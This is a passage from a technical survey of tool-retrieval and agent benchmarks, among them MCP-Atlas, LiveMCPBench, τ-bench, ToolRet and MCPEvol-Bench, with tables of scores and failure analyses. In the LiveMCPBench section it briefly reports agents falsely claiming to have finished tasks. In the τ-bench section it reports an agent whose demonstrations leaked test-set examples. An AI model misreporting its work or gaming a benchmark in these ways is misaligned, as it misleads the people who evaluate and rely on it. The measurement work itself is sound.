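| BM25 | 27.8 | 32.4 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| ToolGen model trained on ToolBench requests | 95.7 | 43.8 |
| ToolGen model trained on short requests | 86.6 | 87.8 |

The model that was almost perfect on ToolBench's own requests did worse than OpenAI's embeddings on the short ones. Training on short requests doubled its score on them, but its score on ToolBench's multi-tool requests then fell by 17 points in G2 and 23 in G3. The model seems to have learned a particular style of request along with the tools.

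The 87.8% has the same weakness as the 95.7%, since one automatic procedure generated both the training and the test requests. How well either version would handle requests from real users is unknown.

BM25 and OpenAI's embeddings, which had no training on ToolBench, did slightly better on the short requests. For BM25, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the improvement could be due to chance. The absolute scores also need some caution. Chakraborty and colleagues found that BM25 put a correct tool in its top five for 68.9% of ToolBench requests, far more often than it put one in its top 50 here. They used different requests, and BM25 may also have searched different text.

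### Short requests and vague requests

A short request can still be specific. "Create a branded short link" states exactly what the tool has to do. *Tool Retrieval Bridge* (2026) tests vagueness more directly by comparing ToolBench's requests with a vague version of the benchmark. On the vague version, the average of NDCG@5 and NDCG@10 fell by up to 50% for BM25 and up to 31% for ToolBench's own trained retriever, whose largest loss was on requests for several tools from one category.

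Word matching may explain why BM25 handled the short requests but not the vague ones. A story about a birthday party can make BM25 retrieve irrelevant party and calendar tools, so removing the story should help. But if the request also loses the few words that describe the tool's function, BM25 has nothing left to match.

Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *AgentSearchBench*, which tests searches for AI agents instead of single tools. They collected 9,759 agents from public platforms and tested retrievers with 2,952 concrete tasks and 259 high-level goal descriptions. They determined which agents were suitable by running them on the tasks and having a language model grade the results. The table gives NDCG@10.

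| Retriever | Concrete tasks | High-level descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 26.7 | 13.4 |
| bge-large | 28.2 | 19.3 |
| ToolRet's trained retriever | 31.7 | 19.9 |

BM25 again lost about half its score. The retriever trained on ToolRet's data was the best of the three on concrete tasks but had almost no advantage over bge-large on high-level descriptions. The two columns differ in more than wording, since an agent had to do well on about ten related tasks to count as fully suitable for a description. Wu and colleagues also used the same three retrievers to choose which agents to run on each task, which may have favored these retrievers over others.

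### The best ToolRet scores of 2026

Zhu and colleagues report the highest scores in recent work. The averages below cover ToolRet's three categories, first with the original labels and then with substitutes counted as correct.

| Retriever | NDCG@10, original labels | NDCG@10, with substitutes | Completeness@10, original labels | Completeness@10, with substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 39.4 | 45.4 | 40.1 | 44.5 |
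| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 45.8 | 54.3 | 46.7 | 52.0 |
| Tool-Embed-4B | 52.0 | 57.1 | 51.2 | 54.2 |

Tool-Embed-4B's 52.0 is not directly comparable with the 35.5 of the best re-ranker in 2025, because Zhu and colleagues used expanded documentation and probably also included the instructions that GPT-4o wrote from the correct tools. BM25's score suggests that they did include the instructions. BM25 hasn't changed since 2025, and its 39.4 is close to its earlier score with instructions (36.5) but far above its score without them (22.3). The best earlier result with instructions was 47.5, so the improvement is only 4.5 points, and some of that may come from the documentation.

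Even with substitutes counted as correct, Tool-Embed-4B found a complete set of tools within its first ten results for only 54% of requests on average. It did much better on code functions (71%) than on web APIs (42%).

Searching separately for each step of a request could help, at least for some types of tool. When Zhu and colleagues gave Tool-Embed-4B the steps from their labeling procedure, its NDCG@10 under the original labels rose from 55.6 to 82.1 on code functions and from 44.6 to 54.2 on web APIs. On customized apps, it fell slightly, from 55.9 to 54.4. The researchers regard these results as an upper bound because the language model that wrote the steps had seen the correct tools and knew how many there were, information a real agent would lack.

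Finding more of the right tools doesn't guarantee that the system will choose them. *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* (August 2026) uses ToolRet to test pipelines in which a retriever selects 15 tools and a re-ranker chooses the best one. Replacing BM25 with Amazon's Titan embeddings raised recall@15 from 0.549 to 0.625, but the share of requests with a correct final choice stayed between 0.388 and 0.397 across the paper's three pipelines. ToolBench's trained retriever did slightly worse, at 0.378, even though many of ToolRet's tools come from ToolBench.

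## MCP-Atlas and tool search: finding tools on live servers

ToolRet's tools come from a fixed collection that researchers assembled, while an agent that uses MCP gets its tools from running servers. The agent's program connects to a server, requests a list of its tools, and receives each one's name, description and parameters. The model's calls then go to the same server. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Language to Action* that the protocol specifies how an agent can reach a tool but not which tool it should choose. They collected 5,642 servers from three online directories, so there are many tools to choose from.

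Some MCP benchmarks give the agent a short list of tools for each task, while others make it search for them. The two designs lead to very different explanations for why agents fail.

### A short list for every task

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) uses short lists of tools. Experts wrote the benchmark's 1,000 tasks, which run on 36 real servers with 220 tools for web search, maps, files, databases, code and financial data. The servers impose real rate limits and return real error messages. The researchers kept each server at one version and filled the databases and documents with fixed content so that the correct answers stay the same.

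The requests name no server, tool or parameter. In one, the user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on advertising controls, and also asks when the company's own most engaging campaign of 2015–2023 started and what area it covered. The agent has to work out that it needs both a source of research papers and the company's Notion database. This task is among the 98.6% that require at least two servers.

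Each task gives the model 6 to 37 tools, with an average of 15. Completing the task requires two to eight of them, and the others are distractors with similar functions. The researchers chose these lists in advance. The public half of the data, released as *MCP-Atlas* on Hugging Face, includes the list for every task.

MCP-Atlas uses no retriever, so c is 1 for every task in the identity S = c·a + (1 − c)·b, and the pass rate equals a. In effect, the benchmark reports an oracle score with distractors. It tests whether a model can choose among a dozen or so tools and carry out a long series of calls, but not whether an agent could find those tools in a large catalog. It is also unclear how much the distractors lower the scores, because Bandi and colleagues left experiments that vary them to future work.

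### Scoring by claims

Each task has a list of facts that a correct answer should contain, which Bandi and colleagues call claims. There are 4.7 claims per task on average. A language model checks the agent's final answer against each claim and scores that claim 1, 0.5 or 0. The average score is the answer's coverage, and the agent passes the task if coverage is at least 0.75. The agent can use any tools, since only its final answer is scored.

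The advertising task has five claims: the paper's title, its abstract, the three-way tie for the highest engagement rate, the three campaigns' start dates, and their areas. Scale AI's leaderboard page for the benchmark describes one model that finds the paper but not the campaign data, so its coverage is 2/5 = 0.4 and it fails. GPT-5 reports the tie and the details of all three campaigns, and scores 1.0.

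Each task has four to seven claims, and an answer can miss one entirely and still pass. An agent that left out all three campaign areas, for example, would still score 0.8. Extra false statements also don't lower the score unless they affect a claim. The pass rate therefore somewhat overstates how often a user would get a fully correct answer.

The choice of judge affects scores less on MCP-Atlas than on StableToolBench. Bandi and colleagues had three language models judge every answer, and each agent's pass rate varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points depending on the judge. Fixed claims probably help because they specify what a good answer should contain, rather than leaving that to the judge.

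### Leading scores

In late October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led the leaderboard with 88.1%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 with 85.8%. The margins of error are about 2 points, so the order of the top models is uncertain. The best score in the revised paper, from earlier in 2026, was 82.2%.

MCP-Atlas scores from before April 2026 aren't comparable with later ones. That month, Scale AI upgraded the judge, added retries for temporary tool errors, and replaced the 20-turn limit with a limit of 100 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5 led with 62.3% under the old rules and scores 69.8% under the new ones.

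Many models also score higher on the 500 public tasks than on the 500 private ones, by up to 9.6 points. Some models may have seen public tasks during training, but Bandi and colleagues caution that the gaps don't prove it.

### What went wrong in the failed tasks

Bandi and colleagues used an automated procedure to assign one main cause to each of about 6,900 failures by 20 models. They classified 63.3% as cognitive and 36.7% as related to tool calls.

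| Cognitive failures | Share | Tool-call failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping too early | 18.7% | Calling no tools | 10.5% |
| Misunderstanding the task | 15.1% | Failing to recover from an error | 10.3% |
| Combining results incorrectly | 12.0% | Choosing the wrong tool | 9.0% |
| Misreading a tool's response | 7.6% | Writing a malformed call | 6.9% |
| Other | 9.9% | | |

Choosing the wrong tool caused only 9% of failures. The models had a short list that already included the right tools, and they more often failed because they gave up too soon or mishandled the information they found.

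Weaker models fail more often, so they count more heavily in these totals. The three lowest-scoring models account for nearly a quarter of all failures, and about half of their failures involved tool calls. OpenAI's o3 Pro called no tools in 40% of its failures.

An older breakdown on Scale AI's page shows almost the opposite. In it, tool-use problems make up roughly 48% to 69% of each model's failures, and the most common is calling no tools. Newer models are probably one reason for the change. The new retries and call limit may be another, because they prevent some failures that have little to do with the model's understanding. The failure categories also changed.

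The paper's detailed comparison of models needs particular caution. Bandi and colleagues observe that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rarely stop early, unlike their predecessors, but more often combine results incorrectly, and they suggest that this pattern is new among the most advanced models. However, GLM-5.1, an open model from another company, has almost the same profile.

| Share of failures | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.1 | Other 17 models |
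|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping too early | 3.8% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 11.0–42.8% |
| Combining results incorrectly | 25.0% | 19.8% | 22.5% | 4.5–16.9% |
| Choosing the wrong tool | 1.7% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 6.6–14.1% |
| Malformed calls | 11.8% | 11.6% | 13.9% | 2.7–9.5% |
| Logical errors | 8.9% | 11.2% | 8.8% | 1.2–5.2% |

In each of the five categories, three models from three companies fall outside the range of all the others, on the same side. Muse Spark, the best model in the paper, does not show this pattern. A change in the automated diagnosis between batches of models would explain the pattern at least as well as a change in the models. The overall split is less affected, because the three models' shares of tool-call failures are all close to the average.

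### LiveMCPBench: the agent has to search

*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has agents search for tools instead of giving them a short list. It has 95 everyday tasks, such as summarizing the news and saving it as a PDF, and a catalog of 527 tools on 70 servers. The agent starts with one function for searching the catalog and another for running a tool. Each search returns five tools, and the agent can search any number of times.

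The retriever compares the agent's query with descriptions of both the server and the tool. If the two similarities are s₁ and s₂, the tool's score is:

score = s₁ · s₂ · max(s₁, s₂)

A tool with similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.32, while one with 0.65 for both scores 0.27. The formula favors one strong match over two moderate ones, so a vaguely described tool can still rank well if its server is clearly relevant.

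Claude Sonnet 4 completed 78.9% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4 70.5% and GPT-5 52.6%. The other nine models scored between 30% and 49%. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with people on about 80% of the Claude runs. They disagreed most often because the judge accepted an agent's false claim that it had finished.

People then sorted the failures of the two Claude models into four groups:

| Type | Share | Example |
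|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 50.0% | A search for converting a YouTube video to MP3 misses a tool described as extracting audio tracks |
| Query | 13.3% | The agent searches for one tool that can do the whole task, when it needs two |
| Tool call | 18.3% | The agent writes "path name" for a parameter called "path" |
| Other | 18.3% | A network timeout makes the agent give up |

These percentages are consistent with a total of 60 failures, so the 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points. Mo and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck for MCP agents, but they diagnosed failures in only the best two of the 12 models. The possible gain is limited even for these two. If half of Sonnet 4's 20 failures were due to retrieval, perfect retrieval would raise its score to at most 89%.

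### Why the two breakdowns differ

MCP-Atlas attributes most failures to the model's understanding, while LiveMCPBench attributes half to retrieval. The main reason for the difference is that the prompt in MCP-Atlas always contains the necessary tools, so retrieval can't fail. In LiveMCPBench, an agent that fails to find the right tool never reaches the point where it could misread the tool's response.

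The studies also categorize failures differently. Mo and colleagues based their categories on the parts of their agent, so none covers stopping early or combining results incorrectly. Such failures would have to count as "other" or as one of the remaining types. The studies used models from different periods, and people diagnosed the failures in one study while an automated procedure diagnosed them in the other.

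The two results are therefore compatible. A developer who connects an agent to 15 carefully chosen tools should expect problems more like those in MCP-Atlas, while one who connects it to hundreds should also expect many failures from search.

### The same tasks with and without a short list

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. It gives four models the same 150 tasks, first with a short list that includes all the necessary tools and then with tools retrieved from a catalog of 1,168. A dense retriever searches the catalog once, using the task as the query. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed in one attempt.

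| Tools in the prompt | Claude Haiku | Kimi | MiniMax | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list with all needed tools | 37.3 | 42.7 | 44.0 | 54.0 |
| 4 retrieved | 16.7 | 21.3 | 18.0 | 22.7 |
| 8 retrieved | 21.3 | 24.7 | 24.0 | 30.7 |
| 16 retrieved | 24.0 | 33.3 | 31.3 | 38.0 |
| 32 retrieved | 28.7 | 34.7 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| All 1,168 | – | – | 36.0 | – |

With eight retrieved tools, the models lost 16 to 23 points. Qwen lost the most, and its lead over Haiku shrank from 17 points to 9. Scores measured with a short list of tools can therefore exaggerate the gap between two models in a system that has to search for tools. Retrieving more tools helped every model, so missing tools evidently lowered scores more than extra distractors did.

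The scoring may exaggerate these losses. Kamiński and colleagues used recorded server responses to make the test repeatable, so if an agent finds a good substitute tool that is not in the recording, its call returns an error. StableToolBench has the opposite problem, because its simulator can generate a made-up but useful response when an agent calls the wrong tool.

### Tool search in commercial interfaces

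Anthropic made tool search a product feature in November 2025, announcing it in *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*. The developer still sends every tool definition to Anthropic's servers but marks most of them for later loading. At first, Claude's context contains only the search tool and any tools the developer chose to keep loaded. When Claude needs another tool, it writes a query, and the matching definitions go into its context.

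Anthropic's current documentation, *Tool search tool*, describes two built-in search methods, BM25 and regular expressions (patterns that match text). Both search the names and descriptions of tools and their arguments, and return up to five tools unless Claude asks for more. Developers who want a dense retriever have to supply their own.

Both built-in methods match words, but the model writes the query, which reduces the vocabulary problem from the Linear example. Claude can cover different wordings by searching for "issue|ticket|bug", a pattern that matches any of the three words.

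OpenAI followed with its own tool search in March 2026, announced in *Introducing GPT-5.4*. According to OpenAI's *Tool search*, the model first sees the name and description of each MCP server, or of each group of functions that the developer has defined, and then loads the functions it needs. The model may therefore never open a server whose description is unclear. OpenAI recommends fewer than ten functions per group. Developers can let OpenAI run the search or run it themselves.

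The companies published these results:

| Test | All tools in the prompt | With tool search |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, accuracy of Claude Opus 4 | 49% | 74% |
| Anthropic, accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.5% | 88.1% |
| Anthropic, tokens used before work begins | about 77,000 | about 8,700 |
| OpenAI, accuracy of GPT-5.4 | not given | "same accuracy" |
| OpenAI, total tokens | not given | 47% fewer |

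Tool search eliminated about half of Opus 4's errors and 42% of Opus 4.5's. Opus 4.5 gained fewer points partly because it made fewer errors without tool search. Anthropic describes the tests only as internal "MCP evaluations" with large tool libraries. It doesn't disclose the number of tasks or tools, the scoring method, or which kind of search it used, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison.

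OpenAI's test on 250 MCP-Atlas tasks is easier to interpret because all 36 servers were connected, so without tool search GPT-5.4 saw the whole catalog instead of the usual short list. OpenAI doesn't give the accuracy in either condition or explain how it chose the tasks. If accuracy was around 70%, the margin of error for the difference between two runs of 250 tasks is about 8 points, so the reported "same accuracy" doesn't rule out a moderate gain or loss.

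The two companies also count tokens differently. Anthropic's example counts those in the context before the agent starts work, while OpenAI's 47% covers all the tokens used during the tasks. OpenAI's figure is closer to what a customer would save, although prices also depend on how many tokens the provider can reuse from earlier requests. Both companies keep the earlier part of the conversation reusable by adding newly found tools later instead of changing the beginning.

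### Examples attached to a tool

Along with tool search, Anthropic introduced a field for sample calls in a tool's definition. Anthropic recommends one to five sample calls per tool. In its example, a tool for creating support tickets accepts a due date, a user's ID and contact details. The tool's schema requires the date to be text but does not specify a format. Three sample calls show that dates look like "2024-11-06" and IDs like "USR-12345", and that urgent tickets include full contact details.

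In SambaNova ToolBench, a separate retriever chose the demonstrations. These examples are part of the tool's definition, so an agent that finds the tool should also receive them. They show how to fill in one call but not how to combine several tools, which was an important use of demonstrations in the earlier benchmarks.

Anthropic reports that the examples raised accuracy on "complex parameter handling" from 72% to 90% in internal tests. It does not identify the model, the tasks or the number of trials, and it does not compare the examples with a description that states the same rules in words. In the τ-bench experiment by Patel and colleagues, agents did far better with documentation that stated such a rule than with sample calls. Part of Anthropic's gain may therefore come from information that the descriptions lacked.

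### Searching again after a poor result

If a system searches for tools only once and misses one the agent needs, the agent can't find it later. An agent that controls the search can try other words, or break the task into steps and search for each one. It can also wait to search until a tool's response shows what it needs next.

Searching more than once could help a lot. Suppose a single search finds a given tool 60% of the time. For a task that needs four tools, about the average in MCP-Atlas, the chance of finding all four would be only 13%. With three independent searches per tool, the chance of finding each one would rise to 94%, and the chance of finding all four to 77%. Real searches are not independent, though, because a badly described tool may be hard to find with any query.

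The agent also has to notice when a search has failed. An empty result makes the failure obvious, but a retriever that always returns its five best matches may return five plausible tools that can't do the task. Mo and colleagues found that agents often did not improve their queries after a poor result.

In LiveMCPBench, the two most successful models, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, averaged 3.0 and 4.4 searches per task, while eight of the 12 models averaged between 1.2 and 1.8. But GPT-5 averaged 2.9 and succeeded far less often than Sonnet 4, so searching more does not by itself ensure success. These three models also used 6 to 7 million tokens each in the experiment, compared with 2 to 4 million for each of the others.

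Repeated search may make the choice of retriever less important. Mo and colleagues varied the retriever's settings for Sonnet 4:

| Retriever | Tools per search | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 1 | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 5 | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 10 | 78.9% |
| BGE-M3 | 5 | 76.8% |

On LiveMCPBench, changing the embedding model reduced the number of completed tasks by only two out of 95, which was not statistically significant. Replacing BM25 with embeddings made a much larger difference on APIBench, where the model received one document and could not search again. But the LiveMCPBench experiment compared two dense retrievers and included neither BM25 nor a run limited to one search, so it doesn't show how much the ability to search again accounts for the small difference.

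ToolRet gives every retriever the same queries, so recall and completeness describe the retriever. When an agent searches repeatedly and writes its own queries, completeness also depends on the agent. A retriever with mediocre scores on fixed queries could work well with an agent that rewords its searches, while a better retriever could help little if the agent accepts the first result.

### Long context windows instead of retrieval

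GPT-5.4 accepts up to a million tokens, enough for all the tools in MCP-Atlas and for many companies' entire collections. Putting every tool in the prompt guarantees that c is 1, but it may reduce a because the model has to find the right tools in a long text full of distractors.

In one of OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.4 became much less accurate as the conversation got longer. The model had to pick out the right item from eight similar ones, and it scored 97.3% with 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, 79.3% with 128,000 to 256,000, and 36.6% with 512,000 to a million. Tool definitions are more clearly labeled than the text in this test, so the results don't transfer directly, but they show that a model can accept a long text without being able to use all of it reliably.

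The evidence on whether tool search improves accuracy is mixed. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude begins to choose tools less accurately at 30 to 50 tools, and both Claude models in Anthropic's tests did better with tool search. But in OpenAI's test, GPT-5.4 was about as accurate with all 220 tools in the prompt as with tool search. The same may be true of other recent models with catalogs of this size.

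In the DynamicMCPBench experiment, MiniMax completed 36.0% of the tasks with all 1,168 tools in its prompt, 12 points more than with eight retrieved tools and about the same as with 32. A poor or overly narrow search can therefore be worse than no search, as Laddha and colleagues also found with BM25. MiniMax did best with the short list, at 44.0%, but that 8-point advantage over the full catalog is within the margin of error.

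The full catalog was also expensive. Kamiński and colleagues tested it on only one model because its prompts were 10 to 30 times as long as those in any other condition. Caching can lower the cost of sending the same list repeatedly, but the definitions still take up context space that the agent may need for documents and tool responses. A long context window can make retrieval optional for a few hundred tools, but Arcade's full catalog would not fit in GPT-5.4's window.

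## Repeated runs and changed tools: what one pass rate leaves out

Suppose two agents each pass 80% of a benchmark's 100 tasks. The first always passes the same 80 tasks and fails the other 20. The second has a 0.8 probability of passing any task, independently on each run. Over eight runs of each task, the first agent succeeds every time on 80% of the tasks, and the second on only 0.8⁸, or about 17%. A company could give the first agent the tasks it can do and send the rest to people, but it couldn't divide the work this way with the second, because nobody could tell in advance which attempts would fail.

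### pass^k and τ-bench

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure that separates the two agents. It is called pass^k ("pass hat k"), and it is the chance that k independent runs of a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If a researcher runs a task n times and m of the runs succeed, the estimate is:

pass^k = average over tasks of [ C(m, k) / C(n, k) ]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the fraction is the share of k-run groups in which every run succeeded. With six successes in eight runs, both runs succeeded in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, which gives 0.54 for k = 2. Squaring the success rate of 0.75 would give 0.56, but this shortcut overestimates on average.

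For k = 1, the measure is the ordinary pass rate. For larger k, it lies between two limits:

(pass^1)ᵏ ≤ pass^k ≤ pass^1

The lower limit applies if all tasks are equally uncertain, like those of the second agent, and the upper limit applies if each task either always succeeds or always fails. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits programming tasks where a test can pick out the working solution, but it would reverse the ranking of the two agents. At k = 8, the second would score nearly 100% and the first 80%.

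In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer who wants to change an order or a flight. The agent has all its tools and the company's policy in the prompt, so there is no retriever. A program checks whether the final database matches the correct one and whether the agent's replies contain the required information. The simulated customer words things differently in each run, a source of variation that SambaNova ToolBench lacked because its requests were fixed and sampling was switched off.

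In 2024, GPT-4o passed 61.2% of the 115 retail tasks and 35.2% of the 50 airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks, the average chance of passing the same task in all eight of eight runs, was below 25%. With a pass rate of 61.2%, pass^8 would be about 2% if every task had the same chance of success, and 61.2% if the agent always passed some tasks and always failed the rest. The agent was probably dependable on some tasks and erratic on others.

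Scores have risen a great deal since then. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% on a later telecom version, which implies a pass^8 of at least 94%. Consistency still matters on harder tests. CAR-bench, which tests in-car assistants, reports both an average and a pass^3 score. Among its 2026 baselines, GPT-5.2 has the highest average (68%, against 67% for Claude Opus 4.6), but Claude Opus 4.6 leads on pass^3 (58%, against 53% for GPT-5.2).

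Repeating a faulty test doesn't make it more informative. If a task's answer key is wrong, a good agent fails on every run and looks consistently incapable. Later researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, included corrections to the older tasks in its March 2026 release, *τ³-Bench*. Demonstrations can have the opposite effect, making an agent look more capable than it is. Princeton University's HAL dropped an agent from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agent's demonstration file contained examples from the test set.

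### Consistency, robustness and predictability

The broadest recent study of the subject is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 26 airline tasks without known errors and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Their 12 metrics fall under four headings:

- Consistency compares the outcomes, actions and costs of five runs of the same task.
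- Robustness is the share of its accuracy that the agent keeps under a change. The researchers reworded each request five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, and changed the format of tool interfaces and data.
- Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its actual success.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the violation is.

The outcome part of consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is a task's observed success rate. The first agent from the opening example scores 1 and the second scores 0.36. But with only five runs, chance differences between p and the true rate raise the second agent's expected score to 0.49, and an agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

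Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but rewording the request hurt some much more than others.

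Scores on Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* show how much agents with similar accuracy can differ. Its outcome consistency values are all multiples of 1/26, so they appear to be the share of the 26 tasks that had the same outcome in all five runs. They were probably calculated before the researchers corrected a mistake in the formula. Together with accuracy, this share limits the possible values of pass^5.

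| Accuracy | Tasks with the same outcome in all five runs | Possible pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 83.1% | 20 of 26 | 65–77% |
| 80.8% | 17 of 26 | 54–65% |
| 78.5% | 13 of 26 | 38–50% |
| 73.8% | 12 of 26 | 31–46% |

The first and third agents are less than 5 points apart in accuracy but at least 15 points apart in pass^5. With 26 tasks, the exact gap is uncertain.

The study's overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and it is less independent of accuracy than intended. The study measures predictability with the Brier score, which here is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a score equal to its accuracy. On the leaderboard, predictability rises from 0.41 for the least accurate agent to 0.87 for the most accurate. Some of the modest improvement in reliability may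 therefore just be the improvement in accuracy, which makes the separate metrics more useful than the overall score.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measure because agents are far from perfectly accurate on realistic tasks and developers keep building harder benchmarks. They accept that the measure would be unnecessary for an agent capable enough to succeed every time. Consistency isn't always desirable, though, since a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be of little use.

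### Repeating a task with different retrieved documents

A retriever can make an agent look more consistent than it is. If a system searches once, using the request's exact words, the ranking is normally the same in every run, so a tool missing from one run is missing from all of them. Suppose the search finds every tool needed for 80% of requests, and the agent always succeeds when it has those tools and always fails when it doesn't. Repeating the same requests gives a pass^8 of 80%. If each run worded the request differently, and the search had an independent 80% chance of success each time, pass^8 would be 17%. The two agents in the opening example could therefore be the same system, tested in these two ways.

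*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) measures success over repeated runs with several retrievers. The agent works for a fictional bank with 698 documents on products, rules and procedures. It starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, so it has to find their names there before it can use them. The average task requires about 19 documents and 10 tool calls.

The researchers ran 97 tasks four times each with BM25, with two dense retrievers, with a command line for searching the files, and with exactly the correct documents. They tested five models, one of them with and without extended reasoning. The table gives pass^1, then pass^4, in percent.

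| Source of documents | Average of all six | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 16.8 → 5.7 | 24.5 → 10.3 | 17.8 → 6.2 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 16.5 → 5.8 | 23.5 → 11.3 | 18.3 → 6.2 |
| Qwen3 embeddings | 17.7 → 6.7 | 24.7 → 13.4 | 19.6 → 8.2 |
| Command line | 20.1 → 6.5 | 25.5 → 9.3 | 24.7 → 9.3 |
| Correct documents | 31.9 → 17.4 | 32.7 → 18.6 | 39.7 → 26.8 |

With the correct documents, pass^4 was on average 54% of pass^1, compared with 32% to 38% for the four search methods. Part of this difference is automatic, since a higher pass rate usually falls by a smaller proportion over repeated runs. The rest may come from the searches, because the agent writes its own queries and can find different documents each time.

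The command line had the highest average pass rate of the search methods, and its lead over each of the others was statistically significant. It had no such lead in pass^4. For GPT-5.2, it was the best method by pass^1 and the worst by pass^4, although the gap to Qwen3 embeddings was only four tasks out of 97, well within the margin of error.

BM25 did about as well as the dense retrievers, as might be expected when an agent can search any number of times. Agents averaged 11.4 searches per task with BM25 and about 10 with dense retrievers. Shi, Zytek and colleagues expect the retriever to matter more in systems that allow only one or a few searches.

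Newer models have roughly doubled the best pass rate. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* ranks Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3% but doesn't report pass^k. That average is consistent with a pass^4 anywhere from 7% to 51%.

The τ-Knowledge experiment doesn't separate variation in the documents from variation in the agent or the simulated customer. To do that, researchers could save the documents from several searches for the same task and give each set to the agent several times. Differences in results between sets would then show the effect of retrieval, while differences within a set would show the agent's inconsistency. APIBench would be easy to start with because each prompt contains a single document. HumanMCP and ToolRet would suit a test with reworded requests. On Tsinghua ToolBench, the tool responses and the judge would have to stay fixed, because unstable web APIs and judges would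 make results vary even if the agent were perfectly consistent.

The main obstacle is cost. With 97 tasks, the τ-Knowledge design already required 11,640 runs.

### Misleading tool names

Tools change too, and a benchmark with a fixed collection of tools can't show how well an agent handles those changes. *RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this, with 105 requests and 568 tools. It kept the descriptions of what the tools do but changed the names of tools and parameters, and sometimes added a new required parameter. The table shows how often GPT-4 and people chose the right tool.

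| Change | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 88.6% |
| Small typing errors | 77.1% | 88.6% |
| Reversed or random names | 84.3% | 88.6% |
| Names swapped between tools, or added parameters | 60.0% | 85.7% |
| Mixture of tool and parameter changes | 58.1% | 85.7% |

Meaningless names didn't hurt GPT-4, presumably because it relied on the descriptions instead, but names that belonged to other tools misled it. Few developers would swap names like this, but two servers may well use similar names for different functions. GPT-3.5 also had trouble with typing errors, which lowered its score from 75.2% to 59.0%. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the GPT models' tendency to correct errors. When a model corrects a misspelled tool name, it calls a tool that doesn't exist.

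### How real servers change

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied changes that developers actually make, using 9,273 past versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. Over three months of monitoring, the share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%.

Many old versions no longer run, so the benchmark mostly uses simulated updates. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote the code of 123 servers over five rounds, choosing from 11 kinds of change based on the real histories. Agents attempted 201 tasks with the original servers, with the servers after three rounds of changes, and with the servers after all five. A language model scored how well the agents fulfilled each task, on a scale from 1 to 10.

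| Model | Original | After three rounds | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 |

After the servers were updated, GPT-5.4 lost 13.7% of its score, Sonnet lost 14.4%, and Opus lost only 5.3%, although the three models had looked equal on the original servers. Most of the additional errors were in planning and interpreting results, and agents rarely had more trouble with the form of a call.

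Liu, Hu and colleagues say the updates disrupt the agents' established workflows. This is doubtful because an agent that starts each task afresh has no earlier workflow to disrupt. A more likely cause is that the researchers wrote the tasks for the original servers and kept those that agents could complete there, so any other version would tend to fit the tasks less well. Their test with 50 real older versions supports this. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on the current servers and 6.63 on the older ones, which is about the same drop as on the updated servers.

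The kind of change also affected the score. Adding a tool lowered it by 0.96 on average, updating a tool's description by 0.81, and removing a tool by only 0.13. In one task, the agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The tool accepted city names and returned trains between all their stations. It still worked that way after its description was updated, but the new description suggested looking up station codes first, so the agent checked only one station in each city and missed the other trains.

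The researchers switched off retrieval to isolate the effect of the updates, so their results don't show whether a retriever would still find a tool after its description changed. Testing this would require indexing the new descriptions after each round and measuring both completeness and the task score. A retriever might help the agent by leaving added tools out of the prompt, but it might also miss a tool it used to find.

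### One function, divided differently

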